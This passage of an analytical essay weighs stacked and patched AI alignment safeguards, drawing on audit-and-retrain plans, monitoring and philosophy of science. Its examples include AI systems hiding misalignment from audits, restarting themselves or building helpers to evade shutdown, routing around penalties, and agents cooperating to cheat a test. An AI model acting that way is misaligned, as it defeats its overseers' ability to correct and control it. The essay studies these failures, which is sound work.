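or about one in 200. A weak monitor can thus be a strong layer against a long project, provided that somebody acts on the alarm. Against a harm that takes one step, it's still a monitor that misses nine times out of ten.

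### Combining half-finished techniques

The most thorough version of stacking comes from Cleo Nardo (2022), in *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*. Most alignment researchers favor working on many techniques at once, because they don't know which will turn out to be the solution. Nardo considers the possibility that none will, and that the only strategy that works is "throwing every half-baked protocol we have at an AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

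Nardo's example combines four techniques:

- "Boxing" runs the system on an isolated computer that can communicate with one person through a narrow channel.
- "Quantilization" has the system choose at random from, say, the best 1 percent of its options, so that it rarely takes the most extreme one.
- "Impact regularisation" penalizes actions that change the world a lot.
- Interpretability translates the system's internal workings into concepts that people can inspect.

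The combined system would pick at random from the top 1 percent of actions, ranked by a rough measure of human values minus a penalty for impact. It would communicate only through a small text channel, and people would inspect its networks throughout. Nardo suspects that it would be safer than a system with only one of the four safeguards, but isn't sure it would still be useful, which matters because a system that does nothing is easy to make safe.

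Nardo proposes searching for better combinations by treating each technique as a building block, as cryptographers do. Researchers would list each block's inputs and outputs, state exactly what it should do, and write it as code that can be swapped for another block. They would then work out which blocks fit together, test the combinations, and try to prove that a combination is safe if each of its blocks works as specified.

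Three of Nardo's reasons for expecting this to work concern how add-ons combine. The first is uncertainty. If researchers are confident that one of their 20 best techniques works but don't know which, they can use all 20. The second is redundancy, as in the Swiss cheese model. If each of 20 techniques had a 20 percent chance of stopping a particular failure, and the chances were independent, at least one would stop it about 99 percent of the time. The third is synergy, since techniques that fail alone might work together.

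In the first two cases, the techniques are in parallel, so losing one does little damage. In the third, the techniques work only in combination, which puts them in series, and losing one could make the rest fail. Nardo's cryptographic style of proof has the same property whenever the conclusion needs several blocks to meet their guarantees. A hodge-podge could therefore look like a stack of 20 layers but depend on every one of them.

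A commenter on Nardo's essay objected to the comparison with Swiss cheese because that model protects a working system against accidents. A misaligned AI system isn't a well-meaning one that has suffered accidents, so preventing every accident won't make it friendly. The commenter compared Nardo's plan to designing a fusion reactor by combining the features of 20 designs that don't work. A feature usually helps only in a particular design. Some of the features were probably bad ideas from the start, and others would conflict, as when one needs outside resources and another cuts the reactor off from the outside. Some might work well together, but nobody would find those combinations without thinking about what produces fusion.

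Another commenter replied that developers can make AI safe in two ways. They can give a system goals that people would be happy to see it achieve, or they can limit the harm from a system whose goals may be wrong. Boxing, quantilization and impact penalties belong to the second approach, and this commenter thought hodge-podge alignment was a promising way to pursue it.

The reply works, but it concedes part of the objection. The barriers in a nuclear plant contain radioactive material without making it harmless, so a protective layer can be useful even when what it contains is dangerous. But someone still has to design a reactor that produces power. Likewise, stacking safeguards can limit what a badly aligned system does without showing anyone how to build a well-aligned one. The fusion objection therefore applies to a proposal that promises good goals but offers only restrictions, not to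 one that promises containment.

Even restrictions can conflict. The comments under Nardo's essay describe one tool that lets people read an AI system's internal state and another that lets them change it. A system that got hold of both could use them to modify itself. Nardo still preferred to use as many techniques as possible while keeping the system competent, rather than the smallest set that seemed adequate.

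### Catching a bad model and training it again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a loop in place of a fixed stack. Its name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. A developer who can't reliably train a well-aligned model on the first throw might still be able to notice a bad one and correct it. The loop has seven steps:

1. Start with a pretrained model.
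2. Train it further to be helpful, harmless and honest.
3. Audit it at several points along the way, using many different methods.
4. If an audit finds a warning sign, quickly identify the approximate cause.
5. Go back to an earlier stage of training and try again, using what the audit revealed.
6. Repeat until the model appears well aligned. If attempts keep failing in the same way, change plans and explain as clearly as possible why alignment seems so hard.
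7. Release the model gradually while monitoring it, and return to step 4 if serious warning signs appear.

The plan rests on the hypothesis that the warning signs will probably stop after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that no longer produces them will very likely be aligned. It is hard to say whether the second claim follows from the first, because that depends on what we can infer about hidden flaws from known ones.

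Anthropic states four premises behind the plan. The main one is that if an early AGI system is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal the misalignment in time. The other three explain why the plan should be a priority. Ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model, so developers need the bumpers. Existing training methods can probably produce an aligned model under good conditions, so it is worth trying again after a failed attempt. And theory won't advance fast enough for developers to predict which attempts will succeed.

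The argument for detection is that a misaligned model would find it very difficult to hide from half a dozen good methods at once. It would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and out of the parts of its internal workings that people can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities from a large number of artificial tests, while people spot-checked its work. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough pre-release testing clearly couldn't have caught.

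More recent experience gives that premise mixed support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that the company then rebuilt its safeguards around defense in depth and closer monitoring. A later bumper caught what an earlier one had missed, which is how the plan should work, but this depended on OpenAI having released the model to only a few people.

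Bumpers is hard to judge by counting add-ons. Its audits are parallel layers, since any one of them can flag a problem. Each round of retraining responds to a particular failure, as a patch does, but it may add no mechanism to the model, which might look as simple after ten rounds as after one. To judge it, a reader would need a record of what went wrong and how deep each correction went. Anthropic wants developers to treat the cause of a warning sign and not merely hide the first symptom, which is the test King applied to duct-tape fixes.

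Anthropic openly gives up "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". It calls for red teams, groups who play the attacker, to build deliberately misaligned models and see whether any get past all the bumpers. A model that did would show that the bumpers are inadequate, but a failure to produce one would be weak evidence of safety, because the teams can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned. The plan covers only systems roughly as capable as human experts, and Anthropic expects both detection and retraining to become less dependable once systems are far better than people at reasoning. By then it hopes that AI systems will be doing much of the safety research. Bumpers is best read as a plan for getting that help from a system that isn't sabotaging the work.

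### Fixing one cause of crashes at a time

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, makes a more optimistic version of this case in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), which criticizes *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI development while researchers work on alignment. He thinks alignment will resemble aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why airplanes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require inspections for metal fatigue, and engineers move on to the next problem. Engineers also test planes before anything goes wrong and build in redundancy, but nobody works on the safety of aircraft that haven't been invented, such as flying saucers.

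Decker defends patches more than layers, and he doesn't think the patches need a unifying idea. He also sees no deep difference between training a model to write working code and training it not to kill people. In both cases, developers train the model to do what they want.

Barak puts aviation's record at about one fatal accident in 16 million commercial flights, but he also uses that record to explain why AI will be harder to make safe. Deaths per passenger-kilometer took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, or by half every seven and a half years. AI could change beyond recognition within one such period. A flight also clearly succeeds if it lands safely, whereas general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

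For most risks of a new technology, Shah and colleagues recommend observing problems and then fixing them. They call this strategy "insufficient" for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because developers can't wait for the first accident. So even their company, which relies heavily on layers of safeguards, rejects Decker's method for the cases that worry alignment researchers most.

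Scott Alexander (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked Decker whether this would work on him. Alexander imagines Decker enslaved by demons who are strong but very slow. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, so he soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength. Decker asks whether the copies might rebel. The demons aren't worried, because beatings have fixed every problem so far, and they plan to beat the stronger slaves too if new problems arise. Decker points out that slaves may obey while they are weak and revolt once they are strong, and a demon beats him for thinking it.

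The story shows that a correction can work for two reasons. The captive may have stopped wanting to escape, or he may have learned that escape attempts get him beaten. Only the first will last once he is stronger than the demons, but the two look the same while he is weak. ELK's two reporters posed a similar problem because they gave identical answers on every scene that people could check.

Decker could answer that AI systems have no desire for freedom and that their errors, like those of airplanes, are unrelated to one another. Alexander replies that no one knows in detail what training does to a model's motives, just as a child punished for stealing cookies may come to respect the rule, fear his parents, or get better at not being caught. He also points out that AI agents, unlike airplanes, can cooperate, as they did to cheat on a test in 2026. Yet he admits in a footnote that bad habits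 from this sort of training don't seem to spread immediately to very different situations, which makes the incident somewhat weaker evidence. Alexander concludes that AI lies at some unknown point between airplanes and people.

Alexander has the stronger argument about the worst harms, but he doesn't refute Decker's method in general. Many of a model's faults are ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an instruction, and a fix for one of those shouldn't stop working because the model becomes stronger. The analogy fails for faults that the model has a reason to repeat and hide. One of Decker's readers made a related point about his plan to wait for real systems before studying alignment. *AI 2040* proposes slowing down only after developers have quite capable systems, so researchers would experiment on real models during the pause. On that reading, the pause gives developers more time to do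 what Decker recommends.

### Living with insecure systems

*Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, supports this approach with an argument from an older debate about computer security. For decades, security experts had warned that badly built computer systems would cause a catastrophe. Odlyzko asked why none had happened and why the world was doing so well. He concluded that people can't build secure systems and wouldn't tolerate the rigidity of one if they could. In his view, people are protected by everything around the computers, including laws, personal relationships, paper records and delay.

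His best example is the fax signature. In the 1980s, while technologists were working on secure digital signatures, businesses happily used faxed ones that anyone could forge. A single forgery seldom did serious harm, because the deal usually also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers that a forger would have had to fake too. Electronic voting became more trustworthy in a similar way when officials added a paper record they could check afterward. Paper ballots aren't secure either, but people have long experience controlling paper-ballot fraud.

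Odlyzko advised engineers to "build dirty", with many overlapping checks, tamper-resistant logs and code that attackers would struggle to understand. This contradicts Yudkowsky, who accepts extra defenses only if they don't make a system harder to understand. They disagree partly about who needs to understand the system, since Odlyzko wants engineers to keep a clean version of the code and give attackers the confusing one. AI developers don't have that option because they don't fully understand their own models.

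The argument strengthens the case for layers outside the AI system. A bank that delays large transfers, or a laboratory that checks who is ordering dangerous materials, can stop some harms no matter what led the AI system to attempt them. But Odlyzko was explaining why society had coped with human attackers, who made mistakes and had limited time. He noted that many weaknesses had been public for a long time without anyone exploiting them. Weaknesses are much less likely to go unexploited when AI systems search software for flaws, and the defenses he admired most work by slowing events enough for people to respond.

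## The view from philosophy of science: some rescues are legitimate

On the third view, a reader has to tell good add-ons from excuses. Philosophers of science have worked on a similar question for more than a century, because scientists patch their ideas too. When an observation contradicts a theory, the theory's supporters often keep it and change something else. This sometimes leads to a discovery, but it can also just delay the theory's rejection.

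### Why a failed prediction has several suspects

Deriving a prediction from a theory requires extra assumptions. An astronomer who uses Newton's laws to predict a planet's position also assumes that no unknown body is pulling on the planet, that the telescope works properly, and that the air bends light by a known amount. Philosophers call these auxiliary hypotheses. If the planet appears somewhere else, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the auxiliary hypotheses is false.

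The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in 1906. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) quotes his conclusion that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that we test all our beliefs against experience together, even those of mathematics and logic, so we can keep any one of them if we change enough of the others.

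Even the observation depends on theory. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines physicists using a radio telescope to measure the positions of distant satellites and getting results that contradict the best theory of gravity. They could blame either that theory or the theory of how radio telescopes work. Lakatos therefore distinguishes refuting a theory from rejecting it. Mercury's orbit contradicted Newton's theory for decades, but physicists gave up the theory only when Einstein offered a better one.

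Developers face the same choice when a model trained by a new method misbehaves in a test. The method may be wrong, or the developers may have wrongly assumed that people labeled the training data correctly, that training ran long enough, or that the test measured the right thing. If they blame the labels, they may well be right, but they can always find something other than the method to blame.

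### Neptune and Vulcan

Karl Popper, who argued that scientific theories must be open to refutation, wanted a rule for telling honest rescues from evasions. According to Schindler's *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, he judged a hypothesis added to save a theory by its effect on the theory's testability. A good one implies something new that could turn out to be false, which gives critics another way to test the theory, while an ad hoc one implies only the awkward result it was meant to explain.

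Two cases from astronomy illustrate the rule. After astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781, they noticed that it didn't move quite as Newton's theory implied. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would account for the difference, and astronomers found that planet, Neptune, a year later. Le Verrier then tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also departed slightly from Newton's theory, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. As Gershman recounts, many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without another planet.

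Popper's rule allows both rescues, since each predicted something that astronomers could look for and might fail to find. Nothing in the form of the Vulcan hypothesis showed that it would fail. So we can use the rule to decide which rescues are worth trying, but we have to test them to know which to keep. The false sightings also suggest that the people who propose an add-on shouldn't be the only ones to check whether it works.

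The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper had asked too much of scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls his alternative a radical revision of Popper's test. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) observes that scientists "have thick skins" and don't drop a theory merely because facts contradict it. He wrote that all theories are "born refuted and die refuted", in the sense that known facts always contradict them. When Newton published his theory, for example, people already knew that it couldn't properly explain the motion of the moon.

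Lakatos therefore judged whole research programs, each a series of theories with a shared core. Supporters of Newton's program refused to give up its "hard core", the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, but freely changed the "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around it. The program also had methods for working on problems, so when a planet was not where the theory predicted, astronomers had calculations they could try.

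A program is progressive if changes to the belt lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only account for facts people already know. Edmond Halley, working within Newton's program, used observations of a short stretch of a comet's path to calculate when it would return. It came back in 1758, 16 years after he died. No rival theory had led anyone to expect that. One held that comets were warnings from an angry God, and another that they moved in straight lines.

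An alignment proposal fits this description fairly well, with its central idea as the hard core and its add-ons as the belt. Lakatos would expect the belt to grow, and would ask whether the newer add-ons had ever dealt with a problem before someone pointed it out. But he set no limit on how long a program could degenerate. A degenerating program can recover, so he wouldn't call its supporters irrational for staying with it, as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, people can't use the standard to decide when to abandon a program.

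### The epicycles that nobody added

Ptolemy's astronomy is the usual example of a theory ruined by patches. In his system, the planets go around the earth. Each moves on a small circle, or epicycle, whose center travels along a larger circle. According to the popular story, medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles to fit new observations, until Copernicus put the sun in the middle and made the additions unnecessary.

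Historians have found little to support this story. Copernicus himself used many epicycles. Owen Gingerich, a historian of astronomy, recalculated the planetary tables that astronomers used in the late Middle Ages and found that they used Ptolemy's original scheme, with no extra epicycles. Schindler notes that Gingerich also doubted anyone can settle how many epicycles either system had, so counting patches doesn't work even in the most famous case of a theory said to have too many.

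Copernicus complained instead that the parts of Ptolemy's system didn't belong together. He compared its supporters to an artist who copies the hands, feet and head from different models and ends up with "a monster rather than a man". For example, Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the sun, and Venus never more than 47. To reproduce this, Ptolemaic astronomers had to assume that the centers of both planets' epicycles always stay on the line between the earth and the sun, though nothing else in the theory explained why they would. In Copernicus's system, both planets circle the sun inside the earth's orbit, so they can't appear far from it.

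If the earth moves around the sun, as Copernicus claimed, the nearer stars should seem to shift slightly during the year, but nobody could detect a shift. He replied that the stars were much farther away than astronomers thought. At the time this looked like an arbitrary excuse, because accepted theories gave no reason to believe it. He was right, but astronomers couldn't observe the shift until the 19th century.

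The penalties in the shutdown story resemble the decree about epicycles, because nothing in the design explains why each should be a million points and not a thousand or a billion. That unexplained number is a better reason for suspicion than the fact that there are two penalties.

### What makes a rescue ad hoc

Philosophers still disagree about what "ad hoc" means. Much of the argument concerns an 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether, a substance that physicists believed carried light. They detected no such motion. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz defended the ether theory by proposing that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by exactly enough to hide the effect.

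Popper used this as his example of a hypothesis that nobody could test independently. In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had already tested it with a different experiment. The hypothesis implied that this experiment should detect the ether, and it didn't. Popper conceded the point but maintained that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's theory. Grünbaum later concluded that an ad hoc hypothesis can have testable consequences, but that when people call it ad hoc, those consequences either have no support yet or have already proved false.

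Many philosophers now treat a hypothesis as ad hoc if it lacks independent support. In 1975, Jarrett Leplin made this one of about a dozen conditions. Another was that the failure the hypothesis is meant to fix should be connected to other problems with the theory. Schindler objects that a theory with only one problem could still get an ad hoc rescue. That seems right, but Leplin's condition is useful for judging designs because critics of patching worry most about failures that share a source.

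Schindler argues that independent support is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hypothesis to escape the charge of being ad hoc. Astronomers had no independent evidence for Neptune before they saw it, yet no record suggests that anyone considered the hypothesis ad hoc. Suppose a creationist explains away some fossils as God's playful writing in stone, then extends the explanation to all fossils. Every new fossil would fit the explanation, but it would still be ad hoc. The discovery of the Higgs particle in 2012 strongly supported the theory that had predicted it. But physicists had called part of that theory ad hoc because it contained many values they had to set by hand, and the discovery didn't explain those values.

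Schindler proposes instead that a saving hypothesis is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. Newton's theory gave a good reason to expect another planet near Uranus, but none to think that the ether squeezes solid objects. Lorentz admitted that he had no reason for one of the assumptions he needed. Some writers, including the historian Gerald Holton, treat whether a hypothesis is ad hoc as largely a matter of scientific taste. Schindler replies that if ad hoc hypotheses were as good as any others, scientists could patch any theory at will and would have no rational way to choose among theories.

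*The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* puts more weight on diagnosis. It defines a solution as ad hoc, and therefore a kind of magic, if no explanation supports it or if it doesn't identify what went wrong. King's pillow on the seat of the shaking car is ad hoc by this definition, even though it makes the ride more comfortable.

These definitions disagree about a few historical cases, but a reader of an alignment proposal can use several of them. Independent support comes from testing an add-on against something other than the failure that prompted it. Nobody can run such a test on systems that don't exist yet, so the reasons for the add-on have to come from theory. Schindler requires that theory to have evidence of its own, since otherwise people could invent a theory to justify any add-on. Alignment researchers have no well-supported theory of what training does to a model's goals, so many of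 their add-ons will look ad hoc whether or not they work.

Ad hoc hypotheses can also be useful. Max Planck reluctantly introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts, solely to make a formula for radiation fit the measurements. Physicists then spent decades developing a theory that explained why he was right. A patch that works for no known reason may likewise show researchers where to look for a better design.

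### Replying to a counterexample in mathematics

Before he wrote about science, Lakatos had studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. His *Proofs and Refutations*, which appeared as a book in 1976, takes the form of a classroom discussion about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, Euler's formula is

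V − E + F = 2

For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof that starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, as though it were made of rubber. Then a pupil describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

One pupil replies that the hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron, and changes the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. It saves the formula, but the class learns nothing about why the formula failed, and someone will have to change the definition again for the next counterexample.

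A more cautious pupil accepts the counterexample and claims the formula only for convex solids, which have no dents or holes, a move called exception-barring. The new claim is true but too narrow. A cube with a pyramid-shaped dent filling one face isn't convex, but it still obeys the formula, since 9 − 16 + 9 = 2.

Lakatos prefers to reply with lemma-incorporation. A lemma is a smaller claim that a proof relies on, and the class looks for the one that the hollow cube violates. Removing a face from the outside leaves the inner surface as a separate piece, so the whole surface won't stretch flat. The class then adds that lemma to the theorem as a condition, so the formula now applies only to solids whose surface will stretch flat after one face is removed. The class added this condition because of the hollow cube, but it also excludes a picture frame, for which V − E + F is 0.

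Requiring that the surface stretch flat doesn't exclude every counterexample. A small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top face gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 instead of 2, and its surface does stretch flat. The ring-shaped face around the small cube makes a later step of the proof fail, so the class has to add another condition. This list of conditions also grows, but each one comes from a particular step in the proof.

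All of these replies have counterparts in AI safety. Developers bar a monster when they reclassify a harmful action as misuse so that it no longer counts against their alignment method. They bar exceptions when they limit a system to tasks on which it has never failed. This may be sensible, but it makes the system less useful.

Lemma-incorporation would have helped the programmers with the shutdown button. In arguing that the system was safe, they assumed that once the shutdown function had run, nothing would keep pursuing the system's goal. When the system restarted itself, they banned restarting. If they had stated the assumption instead, they would have seen that an outside helper could violate it too, before the system built one. Adding the assumption as a condition is enough to rescue a theorem, but the programmers would still have had to make it true of their system.

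### Proving that a kind of patch can't work

Sometimes a single argument rules out a whole family of patches, as in the theory of knowledge. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports many attempts since then to repair or replace the definition. In one well-known case, a driver passes through an area where the residents have put up three fake barn fronts for every real barn. The driver happens to look at a real one and thinks, "That's a fine barn." The belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, so most philosophers say the driver doesn't know it.

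Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, showed that added conditions, such as one about fake barns, will keep running into counterexamples. Suppose knowledge is true belief plus x, where x is anything that usually leads to the truth but doesn't guarantee it. Then a belief can have x and still be false through bad luck. If some unrelated good luck makes that belief true after all, the believer has a true belief and x, but still doesn't have knowledge.

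In one of Zagzebski's examples, Mary looks into a dim living room, sees a man in her husband's usual chair, and takes him for her husband. She has identified her husband this way many times and is almost always right. This time the man is his brother, who she has every reason to think is in Australia. Her belief that her husband is in the living room is reasonable but false. Now suppose her husband is sitting on the other side of the room, where she can't see him. Her belief is then true, but she still doesn't know that he is in the room.

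During the 1960s and 1970s, many philosophers tried requiring that no further evidence would undermine the belief. A strong version of this condition excludes every false belief, because some fact will always count against a falsehood, so the word "true" in the definition becomes redundant. A weaker version allows the counterexamples again. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who concludes from excellent evidence that a patient has a certain virus. In fact, an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies in the blood test are left over from an old infection. The diagnosis is true only by luck, because the patient has also just caught the virus that the doctor named, too recently for it to affect the evidence.

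Zagzebski lists three ways out. Philosophers can choose an x that guarantees truth, choose one so loosely related to truth that lucky cases no longer seem objectionable, or put luck into the definition.

This argument identifies a property that all the patches share and shows that any patch with that property will fail, so it doesn't depend on how many have failed so far. The proof by Friedl and colleagues works the same way, since it also covers training strategies that nobody has proposed yet. Zagzebski's dilemma is also useful when an add-on sounds too strong. A monitor that catches every harmful action would make a system safe, but a proposal that simply assumes such a monitor exists has assumed a solution to the original problem.

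Designs do have an advantage over definitions here. A single counterexample refutes a definition, even if the case would almost never occur, but a design may be good enough if its failures are sufficiently rare and mild.

### Dividing the blame

So far none of this says how much a failure should reduce anyone's confidence in the core. Probability theory can give an answer, and the philosopher Michael Strevens worked out a simple version in 2001. Write h for the probability that the core is sound, and a for the probability that the auxiliary hypothesis is true. Suppose that the two are independent, that failure is impossible if both hold, and that failure is equally likely in every other case. Then

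probability that the core is sound, given a failure = h(1 − a) / (1 − ha)

The numerator is the probability that the core is sound and the auxiliary is false. The denominator is the probability that at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose developers are 70 percent sure that their core is sound and 90 percent sure of the auxiliary. After a failure, the core's probability drops to 0.07 / 0.37, or about 19 percent. If they had been only 60 percent sure of the auxiliary, it would drop to 0.28 / 0.58, or about 48 percent. The less they trusted the auxiliary beforehand, the less a failure counts against the core. Developers who say after a failure that they never really trusted the labels therefore have a relevant point, but only if they held that view before the test.

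The same formula shows the effect of a series of failed rescues. Suppose the core starts with a probability of 0.7, and after each failure the developers replace the auxiliary with a new one they trust as much as the last.

| Confidence in each auxiliary | Core after one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

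Three failures make the core very unlikely to be right if the developers were confident in each auxiliary, but count only slightly against it if each auxiliary was unlikely to work from the start. A reader who knows only that there were three failures can't tell which row applies.

People who begin with different opinions of the core will also draw different conclusions from the same failure. If both give the auxiliary a probability of 0.6, a defender who starts with 0.99 on the core ends at about 0.98, and a skeptic who starts with 0.3 ends at about 0.15. Gershman stresses that this stubbornness can be perfectly rational, although it can also sustain preposterous beliefs. So a critic and a defender can disagree about what a failed test shows without either of them reasoning badly.

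The weakest assumption is that failure is equally likely whenever the core or the auxiliary is wrong. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman argued in 2005 that this simplification of Strevens's was much stronger than it looked. An older example, in Dorling's *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), shows how much can depend on it. In the 19th century, Adams found a mistake in a calculation by Pierre-Simon Laplace that had seemed to explain why the moon was gradually speeding up. With the mistake corrected, the moon's motion contradicted Newton's theory, at least if effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Dorling gives the theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption that these effects were too small to matter a probability of 0.6. Strevens's formula would reduce the theory's probability to 0.78.

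But nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory couldn't explain the moon's motion either. Dorling estimates that only about 2 percent of them, weighted by how plausible scientists found them, would have led anyone to expect it. Given that figure, the probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability of the assumption about small effects falls from 0.6 to 0.003. Even if the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory ends at 0.56 and the assumption at 0.067. So the hypothesis that starts out more probable can still deserve most of the blame.

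Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose instead, as most rival theories had predicted. Marxists could add an assumption to explain the rise, just as astronomers did for the moon, but because of those rivals, their theory lost far more credibility than the astronomers' did.

The same comparison can help us judge a patched proposal. A failure that every known training method sometimes produces is weak evidence against any one of them. A failure is stronger evidence against the proposal's core if a rival method would have avoided it. Critics who cite a failure as evidence against a design should be able to name an alternative that wouldn't have failed.

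Some philosophers object that this only moves the problem, because people now have to justify the probabilities. Dorling's figures are guesses about how scientists of the time would have bet, though he found that fairly large changes to them don't alter his conclusion. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends Popper's approach instead and argues that scientists can test auxiliary hypotheses and rate them by how well they do. In practice the two approaches fit together well, because developers who have tested their monitor separately have a much better basis for a figure like 0.9 than those who are merely confident in it.

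### A theory has to be true, and a design has to work

Philosophers distrust ad hoc hypotheses mainly because they want to know which theories are true. A design doesn't have to be true, so a clumsy one may be acceptable. Ptolemaic astronomers could predict how far Venus would stray from the sun even though they had no good reason for the arrangement that produced the answer. Even in science, Schindler would keep an ad hoc theory that fits the evidence if there is no better one. An engineer can be more tolerant still of a clumsy safeguard, provided the system will only face conditions like those in its tests.

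That condition is serious for alignment proposals, since many are meant for systems that will face new situations. Like an ad hoc hypothesis, a patch fitted to known failures may give us little evidence about new ones. An add-on that also handles flaws it wasn't built for is the counterpart of a novel prediction. Suppose programmers install a monitor to stop a system from building an outside helper, and the monitor later stops a kind of restart they hadn't thought of. That is evidence that the monitor addresses something more general than the original flaw. Whenever someone finds a new failure, developers could look for such evidence by leaving their existing add-ons unchanged and recording how many would have prevented it.

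The new failures would have to be of a different kind from the old ones. Otherwise the add-on would gain no support from them, just as the creationist's account of fossils gains none from another fossil of the same sort. It would also help if the people judging the results had no stake in the proposal, since many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

Scientists can also wait longer to settle a question. Astronomers could search for Vulcan for decades without putting anyone in danger, and Lakatos could tolerate a degenerating program in case it recovered. AI developers have to decide by a certain date whether to release a system, and they may not be able to undo a bad decision. An AI system may also respond to a patch by doing something else, as the one with the shutdown button did, whereas Mercury's orbit stayed the same whatever Le Verrier proposed.

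## Does the system search for what each patch leaves open?

Every patch leaves some cases uncovered. A gap may do no harm for years if the system can reach it only by accident, but a system that searches for high-scoring options will probably find any that lie in the gap. Much of the disagreement over long lists of add-ons comes from this difference. Critics of patching usually assume the system is searching, while people who calculate the benefits of stacking safeguards mostly treat failures as accidents.

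### How one patch leads to the next

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* sets out the critics' argument in rounds. In round i, the system ranks outcomes by a utility function Uᵢ, and the best option it can reach is Xᵢ. People see that Xᵢ is bad and write a penalty Pᵢ, meant to cover Xᵢ and everything objectionable about it. The system now uses

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is zero for every option outside the forbidden category. The best option under the new function looks acceptable, and for a while nothing goes wrong. Then the system becomes more capable and more options open up. The best of them, Xᵢ₊₁, is very similar to Xᵢ, changed only as much as it takes to avoid the penalty. People have to write another penalty, and the next round begins.

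The new option resembles the old one because the penalty removes only the ways of getting that result that people thought of.

In Arbital's example, programmers give a system the goal of making people happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points whenever the AI gives humans heroin. A slightly smarter version switches to cocaine. They ban the known drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. With some effort they define a category that covers forcing any psychoactive drug on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do that. After they ban building machines for this, it considers paying humans to give the drugs, and after they ban that, advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. They penalize persuasion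 too, and the system goes back to helping with the garbage.

The system keeps improving until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

As with the shutdown button, good behavior after a patch is little evidence of how a more capable version of the system would behave. Arbital concedes that the story might end harmlessly if the system kept checking new plans with its users and letting them edit it, but advises against relying on that.

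Arbital expects the pattern when three conditions hold:

- The system chooses actions by their consequences, or runs some other search in which an option similar to the blocked one would meet the same criterion.
- The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the options near the blocked one.
- Nobody has given the system an exact definition of what people value in that domain.

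Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition. If a program avoids playing in the center, its programmer can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is strategically almost the same as the center. Chess is much richer, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its criteria for a good position. Arbital adds that a weak early chess program that kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board might throw it onto the left edge once the programmer forbade the right. So a persistent bad tendency can produce the pattern even when the program searches poorly.

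Because of these conditions, the argument doesn't apply to a system that can only choose among 20 replies that people have read and approved. Arbital similarly recommends having an AI system work within a set of approved strategies rather than choose from everything except a list of forbidden ones.

### A thousand options

A toy case shows how much the search matters. Suppose a system has 1,000 options, and the 50 bad ones score highest on the goal that the programmers wrote down. Whenever the system chooses a bad option, the programmers ban that one.

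A maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring option, still makes a bad choice after 49 bans. A system that chooses at random makes a bad choice 5 percent of the time before any bans, and about 2.6 percent of the time after 25 bans, when 25 bad options remain among 975.

| Bans so far | Always takes the best | Random choice from the best 10 percent | Random choice from all |
|---|---|---|---|
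| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 25 | 100% | 26% | 2.6% |
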